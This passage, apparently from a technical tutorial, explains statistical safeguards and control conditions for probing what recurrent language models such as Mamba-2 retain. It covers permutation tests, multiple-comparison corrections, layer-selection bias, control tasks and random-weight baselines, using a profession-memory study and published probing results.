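The shuffle should repeat the random step of the original design. In the profession study, the researcher assigned professions to prompts at random, so shuffling the professions among prompts repeats that assignment. If the researcher shuffled the 192,000 individual readings instead, the shuffled scores would lie too close to 5%, and chance results would look like findings.

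A small p-value shows that the states and labels are related, but the relation need not come from memory. Suppose a study uses each name, with the same profession, in both the training and test prompts, so that the probe can score well by recognising names. Shuffling the professions prompt by prompt breaks the link between name and profession, so the shuffled scores stay near 5% and the real score looks like evidence of memory. If the researcher instead shuffles the professions by name, so that all of Nora Field's prompts get the same new profession, the shuffled scores are also high, which reveals the flaw.

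Shuffling the labels also reveals leaks in the analysis, if the researcher repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle. In the earlier two-way example, picking the 1,000 best entries of a state before splitting off the test set gave 82% accuracy on pure noise, and shuffled labels would also give about 82%.

Some designs need a control that shuffles labels only within groups, such as states at the same position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Early states worked more often than late ones, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, probes trained on these shuffled labels still averaged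 an area under the curve of 0.55, because position alone was informative. The fair baseline for the real probes, which averaged 0.84, was therefore 0.55 rather than the usual 0.5.

Shuffling cannot distinguish what the model learned in training from what a probe could also decode from an untrained model's state. Making that distinction requires a separate control.

### When guessing does not score at chance

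In small data sets, a probe with no information can score well below the nominal chance level. Suppose a researcher has ten prompts about architects and ten about lawyers, and tests each prompt with a probe fitted to the other 19. When an architect prompt is held out, the training set contains nine architect prompts and ten lawyer prompts. An uninformative probe tends to predict the more common label, "lawyer", which is wrong. The reverse happens for each lawyer prompt, so the score can fall to 0% where chance is 50%.

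An irrelevant feature can have a similar effect. Suppose ten prompts use passages from one book, five with architects and five with lawyers. If a random split puts four architects and one lawyer in the training set, the test set gets one architect and four lawyers. A probe that learns to connect the book with architects will be wrong on four of the five test prompts.

Cross-validation can also widen the spread of scores, because every prompt is used for both training and testing. For example, suppose 100 prompts form 50 nearly identical pairs, and each prompt is randomly assigned one of two labels. A probe that labels each prompt by copying the label of the other prompt in its pair gets both right or both wrong. This leaves only 50 independent results, so the standard error is 7.1 points instead of 5.

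In these cases, the shuffled scores are a better guide than the nominal chance level, because they come from the same splits and duplicates. But a permutation test doesn't make a small data set informative. Liétard and colleagues had only 249 countries and territories, and one of their probes for population had an error 24% larger than the average error with shuffled labels. A few very populous countries may have dominated the squared error. The profession study largely avoids these problems, because its quotas fix the balance of labels in both sets and no book appears in both.

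### Searching 448 layers and distances

The 5.65% threshold allows a false positive in one test out of twenty. There are 448 combinations of layer and distance, or *cells*, so about 22 would pass by chance even if no state held the profession.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of tests, the analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using randomly set weights. The researchers tested many combinations of layer and principal component on 300 sentences from film reviews, and some appeared to track whether the review was positive.

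The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each cell then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/448, or about 0.0001, which corresponds to a score of about 6.5%. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at 5% or less, regardless of how the cells are related. A permutation test needs at least 8,959 shuffles to produce such a small p-value. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the cut-off after each cell that passes. Jiang applied Holm's method to eight tests with 500 random baselines each. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or 0.016 after multiplying by eight. With 448 tests, the corrected p-value would be at least 0.89, so no cell could pass.

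Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the cells overlap. Layer 30 after 512 tokens and layer 30 after 1,024 tokens have the same test prompts, the same right answers and probably similar states, so a lucky score in one often comes with a lucky score in the other. A *maximum-statistic test* accounts for this. The researcher applies the same shuffle to all 448 cells, refits every probe and records only the highest score in the whole grid. After many shuffles, the score that only 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every cell. This threshold would again be about 6.5% if the cells were independent, and about 6.2% if they behaved like only 50 independent tests. The test also needs fewer shuffles because it compares each real score directly with the maxima of the whole grid, and 999 are usually enough.

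Both methods can miss a weak effect that extends over many cells. If 12 neighbouring layers all scored 5.9%, none would pass. A *cluster test* joins neighbouring cells that exceed a preset score, say 5.65%, and compares the size of each group with the largest group in each shuffled grid. An unusually large group is evidence that the profession is decodable somewhere within it. The test doesn't show which cells are responsible, so the edge of the group may not be the distance at which the fact disappears.

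The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false positives among the cells that pass. To keep it at or below 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 448 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/448$. The first $k$ cells pass. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related, which is plausible here.

This procedure suits a map of the whole grid but is risky for measuring how long a memory lasts. Suppose 200 cells close to the fact are clearly decodable and the other 248 hold nothing. The 200 successes relax the cut-off to a p-value of about 0.023, or a score of 5.8%, and about six of the empty cells pass. Six errors among the 206 cells that pass are within the 5% limit, but all six lie at the longer distances, where they would make the memory seem to last longer than it does.

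| Method | What passes in this study | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Cells above about 6.5% | The profession is decodable in every cell that passes |
| Maximum statistic | Cells above a threshold from shuffled grids, probably 6.2% to 6.5% | The same |
| Cluster test | Groups larger than the largest group in 95% of shuffled grids | The profession is decodable somewhere in the group |
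| Benjamini–Hochberg | Cells above a threshold between 5.65% and 6.5%, lower when more cells pass | On average, at most 5% of the listed cells are false positives |

Planning fewer tests is often better than correcting for many. To find out how far the profession stays decodable in one layer, the researcher can choose the layer in advance and test its distances in order from 0 upwards, stopping at the first failure. Every test can use the uncorrected 5.65% threshold. A false claim is possible only if the test passes at the first distance where the layer has no information about the profession, which has a probability of at most 5%.

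### Reporting the best layer

Papers often report only the highest-scoring layer, which inflates the result by chance. If no layer held the profession at some distance, the best of 56 independent scores would still average 5.9%. If every layer had a true accuracy of 30%, the best would average 31.9%. The inflation is smaller when neighbouring layers produce the same errors, but it doesn't disappear.

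The remedy is to choose the layer with one set of prompts and score it with another. The five-part cross-validation on the training prompts already gives every layer a score, so the researcher can pick the layer with the best score and evaluate only that layer on the 3,000 test prompts. Choosing the layer with 1,000 of the test prompts and scoring it on the other 2,000 also works, but it raises the standard error of a 30% score from 0.84 to 1.02 percentage points. Either way, the reported score is a fair estimate for the chosen layer, though another layer may be slightly better.

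The researcher should use the same layer at every distance. If layer 20 scores best at 32 tokens and layer 41 scores best at 1,024 tokens, a curve through the best scores does not show how any one layer's memory changes with distance.

The choice of best layer can also be arbitrary. On a task that required tracking nested brackets, Jiang found between two and four consecutive layers where the probe was right every time. The tie-break determined which layer counted as best, and the result changed between training runs. In a four-layer Mamba, some runs selected the third layer and others the fourth. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% in the third layer but did not reduce it in the fourth, so averaging these results would have mixed two different measurements. Jiang selects the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. In the profession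 study, half a point is less than one standard error at 30% accuracy, so a wider margin would be sensible.

### Comparing layers and distances

Layer 30 scored 5.8% and layer 20 scored 5.5%, on either side of the threshold, but this doesn't show that layer 30 holds the profession and layer 20 doesn't. The difference is 0.3 points, and its standard error would be 0.56 if the two results were independent. A similarly small difference across the threshold between two distances wouldn't show that the model forgot the profession between them.

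A comparison should test the difference itself, prompt by prompt. Miller gives the standard error for two scores on the same questions,

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. Say that layer 20 scores 30% and layer 30 scores 32%. Treated as unrelated, the scores differ by 2 points with a standard error of 1.19, which is weak evidence. If $r$ is 0.5, because both probes find the same prompts easy, the standard error falls to 0.84 and the two-sided p-value from 0.09 to 0.02.

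Counting prompts gives the same answer more directly. In this example, the layer-30 probe alone is right on 351 prompts, and the layer-20 probe alone is right on 291. On the rest, both probes are right or both are wrong, so those prompts don't favour either layer. If the layers were equally good, each of the 642 prompts where only one probe is right would be equally likely to favour either layer, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

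Paired tests can detect differences that hardly matter. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B over 25 tasks. Layer 27 did worse than layer 29 on 24 of them (p < 0.000001), although their average areas under the curve were close, at 0.819 and 0.836. Layer 31 beat layer 29 by only 0.002 (p = 0.024). That difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of layers, and it would be too small to be of much interest even if it were.

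### Variation between training runs

All the intervals so far describe one trained model. More prompts make its score more precise, but they don't show whether another model with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, would keep the fact equally well.

For a claim about a design, such as "DeltaNet keeps facts longer than Mamba-2", each trained model counts as one observation. Suppose a researcher trains four models of each design, and the probe scores within each design have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two averages must then be about 5.2 points to be significant in a two-sided t-test, however many prompts each model processes. Jiang applied this principle when testing Mamba without its short convolution, comparing eight training runs with four on one task, and four runs with four on two others.

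Training even four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model is usually too expensive, but testing a second released model is a partial substitute. Yarden and colleagues repeated their main analyses on Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model for writing code, and found similar trends. Their results are therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run, although two models are too few to measure how much such models vary.

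### What a score near chance can show

Suppose the chosen layer scores 5.4% after 2,048 tokens, which is not significantly above chance. The 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 6.2%, so the data are compatible with either no information or a little. Accuracy would be 6.2% if the profession were perfectly decodable in 1.3% of the prompts and the probe guessed in the rest. The interval therefore rules out all but a very small amount of decoding *by this probe*, which the significance test alone doesn't show.

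The researcher should also work out in advance how small an effect the study could detect. A common standard is an 80% probability of passing the test, which requires a true accuracy about 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. That accuracy is 6.0% for a single planned test and 6.9% with the Bonferroni correction for 448 cells. Halving the detectable effect takes about four times as many prompts, so detecting a true accuracy of 5.5% with a single test would require about 12,000 prompts.

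A probe can also score near chance because it had too few training prompts to detect a profession that the state still stores. Suppose each profession shifts the state by three units in its own direction, and each of the state's 1,048,576 numbers has independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit. A linear probe using the true 20 directions would be right about 85% of the time. A probe that estimated each direction from 600 noisy examples would score only about 7%, because small errors in a million weights add up. If the shift were half as large, the ideal probe would reach 38%, but the fitted one would fall to 5.5%, below the threshold. Real states probably vary in far fewer independent ways, which makes the gap smaller, but a fitted probe's score can approach chance long before the profession is gone.

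The researcher can measure this limit by planting a known signal. At distance 0, the average state for a profession, such as architect, minus the average over all prompts gives a typical trace of that profession. The researcher shuffles the professions among the prompts at 2,048 tokens, which removes any real link, and adds to each state a scaled-down trace of its new profession. Refitting the probe with increasingly strong traces shows how strong a trace must be for the probe to detect it. If the probe reliably finds traces at 10% of their original strength but misses them at 5%, a score near chance on the unshuffled data is evidence against a trace of 10% or more, but not against a fainter one. This assumes that the real trace is about as easy to separate from the noise as the planted one.

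## Control conditions that a real finding must pass

Suppose the probe for layer 20 picks the right profession in 30% of the test prompts after 512 tokens of distractor text, and a permutation test rules out luck. The model may still not have learned to store the profession. The probe may have memorised names, even an untrained network may carry earlier words forward, or the distractor text may contain clues to the answer. The researcher can test each of these explanations by running a variant of the experiment.

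### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They used ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers that process text in both directions, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. A probe could do this by using grammatical information that the network had computed, or just by identifying the word and assigning its usual label, memorised during training.

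To separate the two, they built a *control task* that assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. No grammatical rule predicts these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
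|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe takes advantage of this. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies their method to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model.

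Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns it a "false dichotomy". They define probing as estimating *mutual information*, or how much a network's numbers reduce the uncertainty about a label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a closer one, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label it saw in training. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

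Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe could recover everything in a sentence from the network's vectors. A network can't add information that its input lacks, and two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors. The same applies to a recurrent state. Two prompts that differ only in "architect" and "lawyer" leave slightly different states, which a perfect probe could tell apart until rounding removes the last trace of the difference. Well before that point, the profession becomes harder for a limited probe to extract from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues want researchers to define this ease of extraction more rigorously. The accuracy of a linear probe with 12,000 training prompts is one rough measure of it, but that accuracy means little without the type of probe and the number of training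 prompts.

The control task's score depends partly on how clearly the network represents each word's identity. It is meant to reflect only the probe, because a network can't contain randomly drawn labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2, a Transformer, by comparing the trained network with one that had random weights. Logistic regression got 48.8% of the random labels right on the trained network and 35.8% on the one with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer got 69.6% and 45.7%. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe is too powerful.

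In the same study, selectivity and the random network test ranked the methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues' own prompting method trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. On the trained network, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression. On the random network, it got only 13.1% of the real labels right, hardly better than always choosing the most common label (12.6%), while logistic regression got 38.8%, so by this test the prompting method was the least able to learn the task on its own.

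### A control task for stored facts

The usual control fails in the profession study. It would give each profession a random new label, so "architect" might become "nurse". A ridge probe has one column of weights per profession, so a one-to-one renaming only reorders the columns. The probe would again score exactly 30%, and its selectivity would be zero whether or not the state held the profession. Drawing the 20 labels independently is no better, because the professions would then share about 13 different labels, and merging answers tends to make the task easier.

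The control works for parts of speech because thousands of words share 45 labels, so a probe can use a grammatical rule instead of memorising thousands of entries. In a memory study, however, the researcher wants to read the identity of the word itself. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels for professions and apply them to new prompts, that is evidence *for* storage.

The researcher should instead assign the random labels according to something that could help the probe even if the network has no memory of the profession, such as the name. Suppose a study has 600 names, each of which appears in 20 training prompts and 5 test prompts, always with the same profession. For the control, the researcher gives each name a second profession, chosen at random and never written in the prompt. If the probe gets 30% of the real professions right and 28% of the unwritten ones, recognising names could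 account for nearly the whole result.

In the main design, accuracy on this control can't exceed 5%, because no name appears in both the training and test prompts. Hewitt and Liang note the same limit for their task, where a probe can only guess the random label of a word it never saw in training. Separating the names already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing them, so the control is most useful for judging studies that reuse names.

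A probe on a matrix memory could also memorise a separate rule for each name, because a fact's contribution to the probe's score, $v_0^\top W_c\,k_0$, depends on the name's key as well as the profession's value. To test for this, the researcher can combine each of 30 names with all 20 professions, giving 600 combinations, and use 20 training prompts and 5 test prompts for each combination. The control gives each name its own random renaming of the professions, so that "architect" counts as "nurse" after Nora Field but as "pilot" after Omar Reyes. The labels stay balanced, but what the probe learns about one name does not help with the others.

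If the keys of the 30 names point in sufficiently different directions, a linear probe can learn all 600 combinations. A high control score would therefore mean that the probe may also have reached its real score by learning a separate rule for each name. Such a probe would fail on a thirty-first name, so if the control score is high, the researcher should trust only scores on names that the probe has never seen.

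### Memory without training

An untrained recurrent network still carries past inputs forward, and the linear memory bound allows it as much total memory as a trained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from an LSTM's hidden state, and randomly initialised LSTMs did better than all the trained ones. Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from an untrained LSTM given ELMo's trained word vectors, almost the same as from ELMo's second layer. The control task did distinguish the two, with selectivity of 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

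In other networks, training makes a large difference. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, split a Transformer into two stacks of layers, one to store context and one to predict the next token. Kim calls the first stack "state", but it consists of ordinary Transformer layers rather than a recurrent memory. Linear probes were trained to identify the previous token from the vector at the current one. In one model with 12 layers per stack, the probe's average loss at the top of the storage stack was 2.03 nats after training and 7.09 before. The probe therefore typically gave the right token a probability of about 13% after training and less than 0.1% before. Guessing from word-pair statistics alone gave a loss of 5.24, or about 0.5%. All four models of this kind showed a similar gap between their trained and untrained versions, so the architecture alone accounts for very little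 of what the trained stack retains.

Kim's result can't replace a baseline on a recurrent model. An untrained attention layer probably spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so the previous token hardly stands out. An untrained recurrent layer gives recent tokens more weight, but it may also keep older ones for a long time, because Mamba's usual starting values make different parts of the state decay at very different rates. For example, a gate that starts at 0.999 halves a stored entry's weight every 693 tokens.

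For the profession study, the researcher should create the same 8-billion-parameter model with fresh random weights, run the same 15,000 prompts through it, and repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of penalty. This doesn't require training the language model, so it is practical to test several random versions. Another version keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers. If this version scores much higher than the fully random model, part of the score comes from word vectors that are easy to tell apart.

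If the random model scores 28% where the trained one scores 30%, both states contain the profession, but the result does not support the claim that the trained model *learned* to keep it. A trained model can even score lower than a random one without having a worse memory, since it may have learned to discard words it will not need. The researcher should therefore compare the two at every distance, because a random network could score higher at 32 tokens, where almost everything is still present, and much lower at 1,024.

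### The wrong fact and the wrong moment

A probe may detect that a profession occurred in the text without detecting whose it was. To check this, the researcher can add a second person with an independently drawn profession to each prompt, such as "Omar Reyes: lawyer", and score the probe's predictions against both people's professions. A probe that finds both professions but can't tell which is Nora Field's will still name hers in 52.5% of the prompts, counting the few where both people have the same profession. This is more than ten times the chance level of 5%. However, its predictions will also match Omar's profession in 52.5% of the prompts, whereas those of a probe that always reads Nora's would match his in only 5%.

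For the key lookup, the equivalent control is to multiply the state by another pair's key, as Aquino-Michaels did. The researcher can also repeat the whole procedure on an unimportant detail, such as which of 20 canals the passage mentions. If the new probe does equally well after the same number of tokens, the layer seems to keep words in general, and the result is not evidence that it treats facts about people specially.

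Another control is to probe the state *before* the fact appears. A model that reads from left to right can't have stored the profession yet, so any score above chance means there is an error in the experiment.

*MEMENTO* (2026) includes a good example of such a control, although it studies Transformers and uses a nonlinear probe. Its models divide their reasoning into blocks, write a summary of each block and then delete the block from the attention cache. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block and trained the probe to read its digits from the cached entries for each summary. No passcode appeared in both the training and validation sets. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe recovered 65% of the digits from the second summary, which the model writes while it still has access to the passcode, and 26.7% from the third, which it writes after deleting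 the block. From the first summary, which comes before the passcode, the probe recovered exactly the 10% expected by chance. Without this control, a fault in the data could reasonably have explained the 26.7%. The leak also stayed constant over training checkpoints while task accuracy improved, so *MEMENTO* attributes it to the architecture rather than to learning.

In the profession study, the reading belongs at the last token before the profession, which is the colon in "Nora Field: architect". If the prompt were "Nora Field is an architect", the word "an" would rule out every profession that begins with a consonant. With four vowel professions on a list of 20, a probe that reads only the article would be right 10% of the time, twice the chance level. The article could still be readable hundreds of tokens later, when the researcher would mistake it for a trace of the profession. A reading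 at the colon also reveals names that hint at professions, mistakes in the split between training and test prompts, and states saved one token too late.

### Cues in the surrounding text

An early reading of the memory state can't detect cues in the text that follows the fact. If a language model writes that text as a continuation of "Nora Field: architect", it will probably mention buildings or drawings. A probe could then predict the profession from what the state holds of the last few sentences, even if the state had lost the opening line.

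The control is to predict the label without using the language model. The researcher gives a classifier simple features of the text, such as word counts, and compares its score with the probe's. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe detected whether a question concerned something after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier using only text features reached 94% to 95%, because the year in the question nearly determines the label. The paper therefore doesn't count this result as evidence about the model's internals. In predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or invent something, however, the probe beat word statistics by 7.4 points.

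Even a single number, such as prompt length, can partly predict a probe's target. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether the code the model is about to write will work. The probe's area under the curve was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After the researchers removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden states, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part of its success.

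A more demanding test uses text that suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes 220 requests whose wording is misleading about the kind of capability they call for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified the right kind for 79% of them, while classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings reached about 62%. The equivalent test for the profession study would place a passage set in a hospital after "Nora Field: architect" and check whether the probe's errors shift towards "nurse".

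A text-only classifier for a memory study must not receive the fact. If its input includes the opening line, it will score 100% by detecting the word "architect". With the fact removed, it should score 5% in the main design, because the researcher assigned the passages at random. A higher score means there was a mistake in assembling the prompts, and it is best to fix them rather than subtract the two scores.

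Subtracting a baseline makes more sense when the text can't be randomised. Pimentel and colleagues propose a *gain*, which is how much information a network's representation gives about a label, minus how much a simplified version gives, such as the word without its context. On parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages. The negative estimates in the other six must be errors, since the simplified version can't contain more information than the original. Small differences between two imperfect probes are therefore hard to interpret.

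Position needs its own control. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels within each position, which keeps whatever information position gives about the label and removes the rest. They also gave each position in the model's written reasoning a single random label, a form of Hewitt and Liang's control task that a probe can solve only by identifying the position a state came from. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, probes had an average area under the curve of 0.62 on these random labels and 0.84 on the real ones.

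For one task, the two controls change the conclusion. Qwen 2.5 7B's probe on questions about causes scored 0.524, which was 0.042 above the within-position control but 0.021 below the position-label control. The score also varied by about 0.05 between parts of the data, so it is almost no evidence of a real finding. A memory study that takes its facts from real biographies needs the within-position shuffle, because some professions might tend to appear earlier in the text than others. The researcher would shuffle the professions only among prompts with the same fact position and distance.

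### Shuffling the numbers in the state

Another control shuffles the order of the numbers in the state. Wang and Reid applied the same shuffle to every state before reading it with their Jacobian lens. They scored the lens from 0, if the right word never reached the top 100, to 1, if it always came first. On multi-step questions in Mamba-2, reading the state together with the residual stream scored 0.679, against 0.475 for the residual stream alone. Shuffling the state lowered the combined score to 0.431. The lens therefore depends on the order of the numbers, and it doesn't succeed just because the state contains so many of them.

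On poetry, the lens on the residual stream alone scored 0.029. Adding the state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.114, but adding a shuffled state as a control raised it to 0.092, so most of the gain isn't evidence that the state held the word. The score uses the best rank from any of 63 layers, so a noisy second readout may have raised it by providing more chances for a lucky hit.

Shuffling the coordinates of every state in the same way has no effect on a linear probe that the researcher refits afterward. A ridge probe's predictions depend only on the dot products between states, and the shuffle doesn't change these. For example, (3, 4) · (1, 2) = 11, and after swapping the coordinates, (4, 3) · (2, 1) is still 11. The refitted probe learns the same weights in a different order and makes the same predictions, so an unchanged score is no cause for concern. Applying the *old* probe to shuffled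 states isn't informative either, because its score would collapse whether it had relied on information about the profession or only the name.

A random projection can also mislead. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses hidden states to 64 random combinations of their numbers and refits the probe to measure how much information survives. A high score after this compression suggests a strong signal, so researchers should not expect the score to fall to chance as it would with shuffled labels.

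To make the coordinate shuffle useful for a linear probe, the researcher can draw a new shuffle for every prompt. The refitted probe can then no longer learn which coordinates matter, but it can still use their sum, which doesn't depend on order. A score above 5% would mean that some professions shift the overall level of the state, so part of the probe's original score may come from that shift rather than from a more specific pattern.

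### What each control excludes

The figures in this table assume 20 balanced professions.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Result that would sink the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels attached to names | The probe recognises names that it saw in training | The probe predicts these labels about as well as the real professions |
| A different renaming of the professions for each name | The probe has learned a separate rule for every name | A high control score, together with a score near 5% on new names |
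| Network with random weights | The architecture keeps recent words without training | The random network does as well at the same distance, which refutes learned storage but not decodability |
| Another person's profession | The probe detects a profession but not whose it is | The predictions match the wrong person as often as the right one |
| State just before the profession | Names, articles, a faulty split or misaligned positions reveal the answer | A score reliably above 5% |
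| Text without the fact | Distractor words or prompt length reveal the answer | The text classifier does about as well as the probe |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The probe infers the label from position | The shuffled labels give about the same score |
| One fixed shuffle of the coordinates, for a readout that isn't refitted | The readout succeeds whatever the order of the numbers | The score hardly falls |
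| A new coordinate shuffle for each prompt, for a refitted linear probe | The probe uses only the overall level of the state | The score hardly falls |

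## What probes find at different layers

Yarden and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the recurrent state of every layer in the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and in Codestral-Mamba, which has 64 layers and states of the same size. Their experiment closely resembles the profession study.

### One profession among 150

Each prompt names a person twice and includes an instruction to memorise that person's profession. A list of people and their professions follows, by default with 150 entries for the first model and 400 for Codestral-Mamba. The researchers copied every layer's state after the target person's profession and again after later professions in the list. The task for each layer's probe was to identify the target's profession, out of 20, from these states. In a second version of the prompts, the word "target" marked the right entry.

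Marking the entry raised the probes' scores and made the profession decodable at considerably earlier layers. Codestral-Mamba showed similar trends. The paper plots the scores as curves without listing values, so the difference between the two versions is more useful than any single score.

An early layer may store the profession even if the probe scores low there. Suppose layer 3 stores all 150 professions equally well. A fixed probe can't select an entry by the target's name, so it scores about 5% unless the layer stores the target's entry differently from the others. The layer can do that only if its input at the profession token already identifies this as the requested entry. The scores therefore track where in the network the requested entry starts to be stored differently from the others, which may be well above the first layer that stores it.

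The experiment has several of the safeguards described earlier, but the paper reports no shuffled-label baseline, control task, untrained model or probe reading taken before the profession appears. Comparing the two versions of the prompt partly makes up for this, because a leak through the names or the split should raise both scores about equally. The comparison can't replace a test on an untrained model, since adding the word "target" changes the state of any network, even an untrained one.

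Each layer's score also pools readings from many distances, starting directly after the target's profession. At that first reading, a probe that outputs the latest profession is always right. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a list of 150, these first readings make up 1.3% of the total, and such a probe would score about 6.3% overall. This bias is small, but pooling also hides differences between layers. A layer would score about 29% if its probe were always right in the first quarter of the readings and no better than chance afterwards, or if its probe were right 29% of the time at every distance.

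### Relevance reaches the gates late

Yarden and colleagues also used probes on lists of phone numbers to find where information about relevance appears, meaning whether a token belongs to the requested entry. They recorded the residual stream in each layer at the last digit of every number, then trained a probe on 400 prompts to separate the target from the other entries and tested it on another 100. They scored the probes by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random target above a random distractor. Accuracy would be uninformative because always answering "distractor" is right 149 times out of 150.

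Probes could decode relevance after only one or two layers in the marked prompts, but probe scores took nearly ten layers to level off in the unmarked prompts. Even the marked version depends on recurrent memory, because the last digit comes at least a dozen tokens after the word "target", and the short convolutions of two layers together reach back only six tokens. The unmarked version plausibly takes more steps, because some layer has to carry the requested name across hundreds of tokens, compare it with the name in each entry and pass the result on to the digits.

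The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on each layer's 128 gates, one per head. Relevance became decodable from the gates gradually, over roughly ten layers, starting near the layer where it first appeared in the residual stream. In the unmarked prompts, the gates therefore don't fully reflect relevance until somewhere between the tenth and twentieth layers.

Probes could hardly have found an entry's relevance in a layer's gates before finding it in the layer's input. A layer computes each gate by taking a weighted sum of its input and applying a function that makes the result positive. Any weighted sum of the gate values before that function is also a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe on those values can't beat the best linear probe on the input. The informative finding is that the delay lasts several layers, in which the input contains the information that an entry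 is relevant but the weights that compute the gates make little use of it.

The layer at which relevance first appears is less certain. With only 100 targets in the test set, the score of a probe with no information has a standard error of about 0.03, so a score of 0.54 in a single layer would not be significantly above chance.

The researchers found similar results with a simpler measurement, in which they averaged the gate values over all heads and compared the target's digits with the other digits. Marking the entry increased the difference and made it appear in earlier layers. Unlike a probe, an average can miss heads that respond in opposite directions, because their responses can cancel out.

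This delay is a good explanation for the state probes' results. Mamba-2 layers can store the requested entry more strongly only after their gates distinguish it, and marking the entry makes this happen at an earlier layer. The layers in the two experiments match only approximately, since one used professions and the other used phone numbers. But the gates do affect the answers, since copying their values from marked into unmarked prompts raised accuracy to nearly the level of marked prompts.

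### Reading words from the state with the Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid compared the state with the residual stream in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used the Jacobian lens to look for intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" in the question about the Space Needle. The model's weights supply part of the information, so these concepts are not stored facts in the sense used so far. The results show where a concept is readable, but they don't measure how well a state retains an arbitrary pairing.

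The scores again run from 0 to 1 and depend on the best rank that the right word reaches in any layer. The scale is logarithmic, so a word whose best rank is 10 contributes about 0.5. For the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the scores were:

| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best of three lenses | State, Jacobian lens | State and residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
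| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The three lenses are the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. The state scored higher than all three on every task. The Jacobian lens is not always the best way to read the residual stream, so comparing only the two Jacobian scores can exaggerate the state's advantage. On order of operations, for example, the gap shrinks from 0.335 to 0.129 when the tuned lens is used on the residual stream. Shuffling the state's numbers lowered its score from 0.557 to 0.021 on multi-step questions, but only from 0.101 to 0.049 on poetry.

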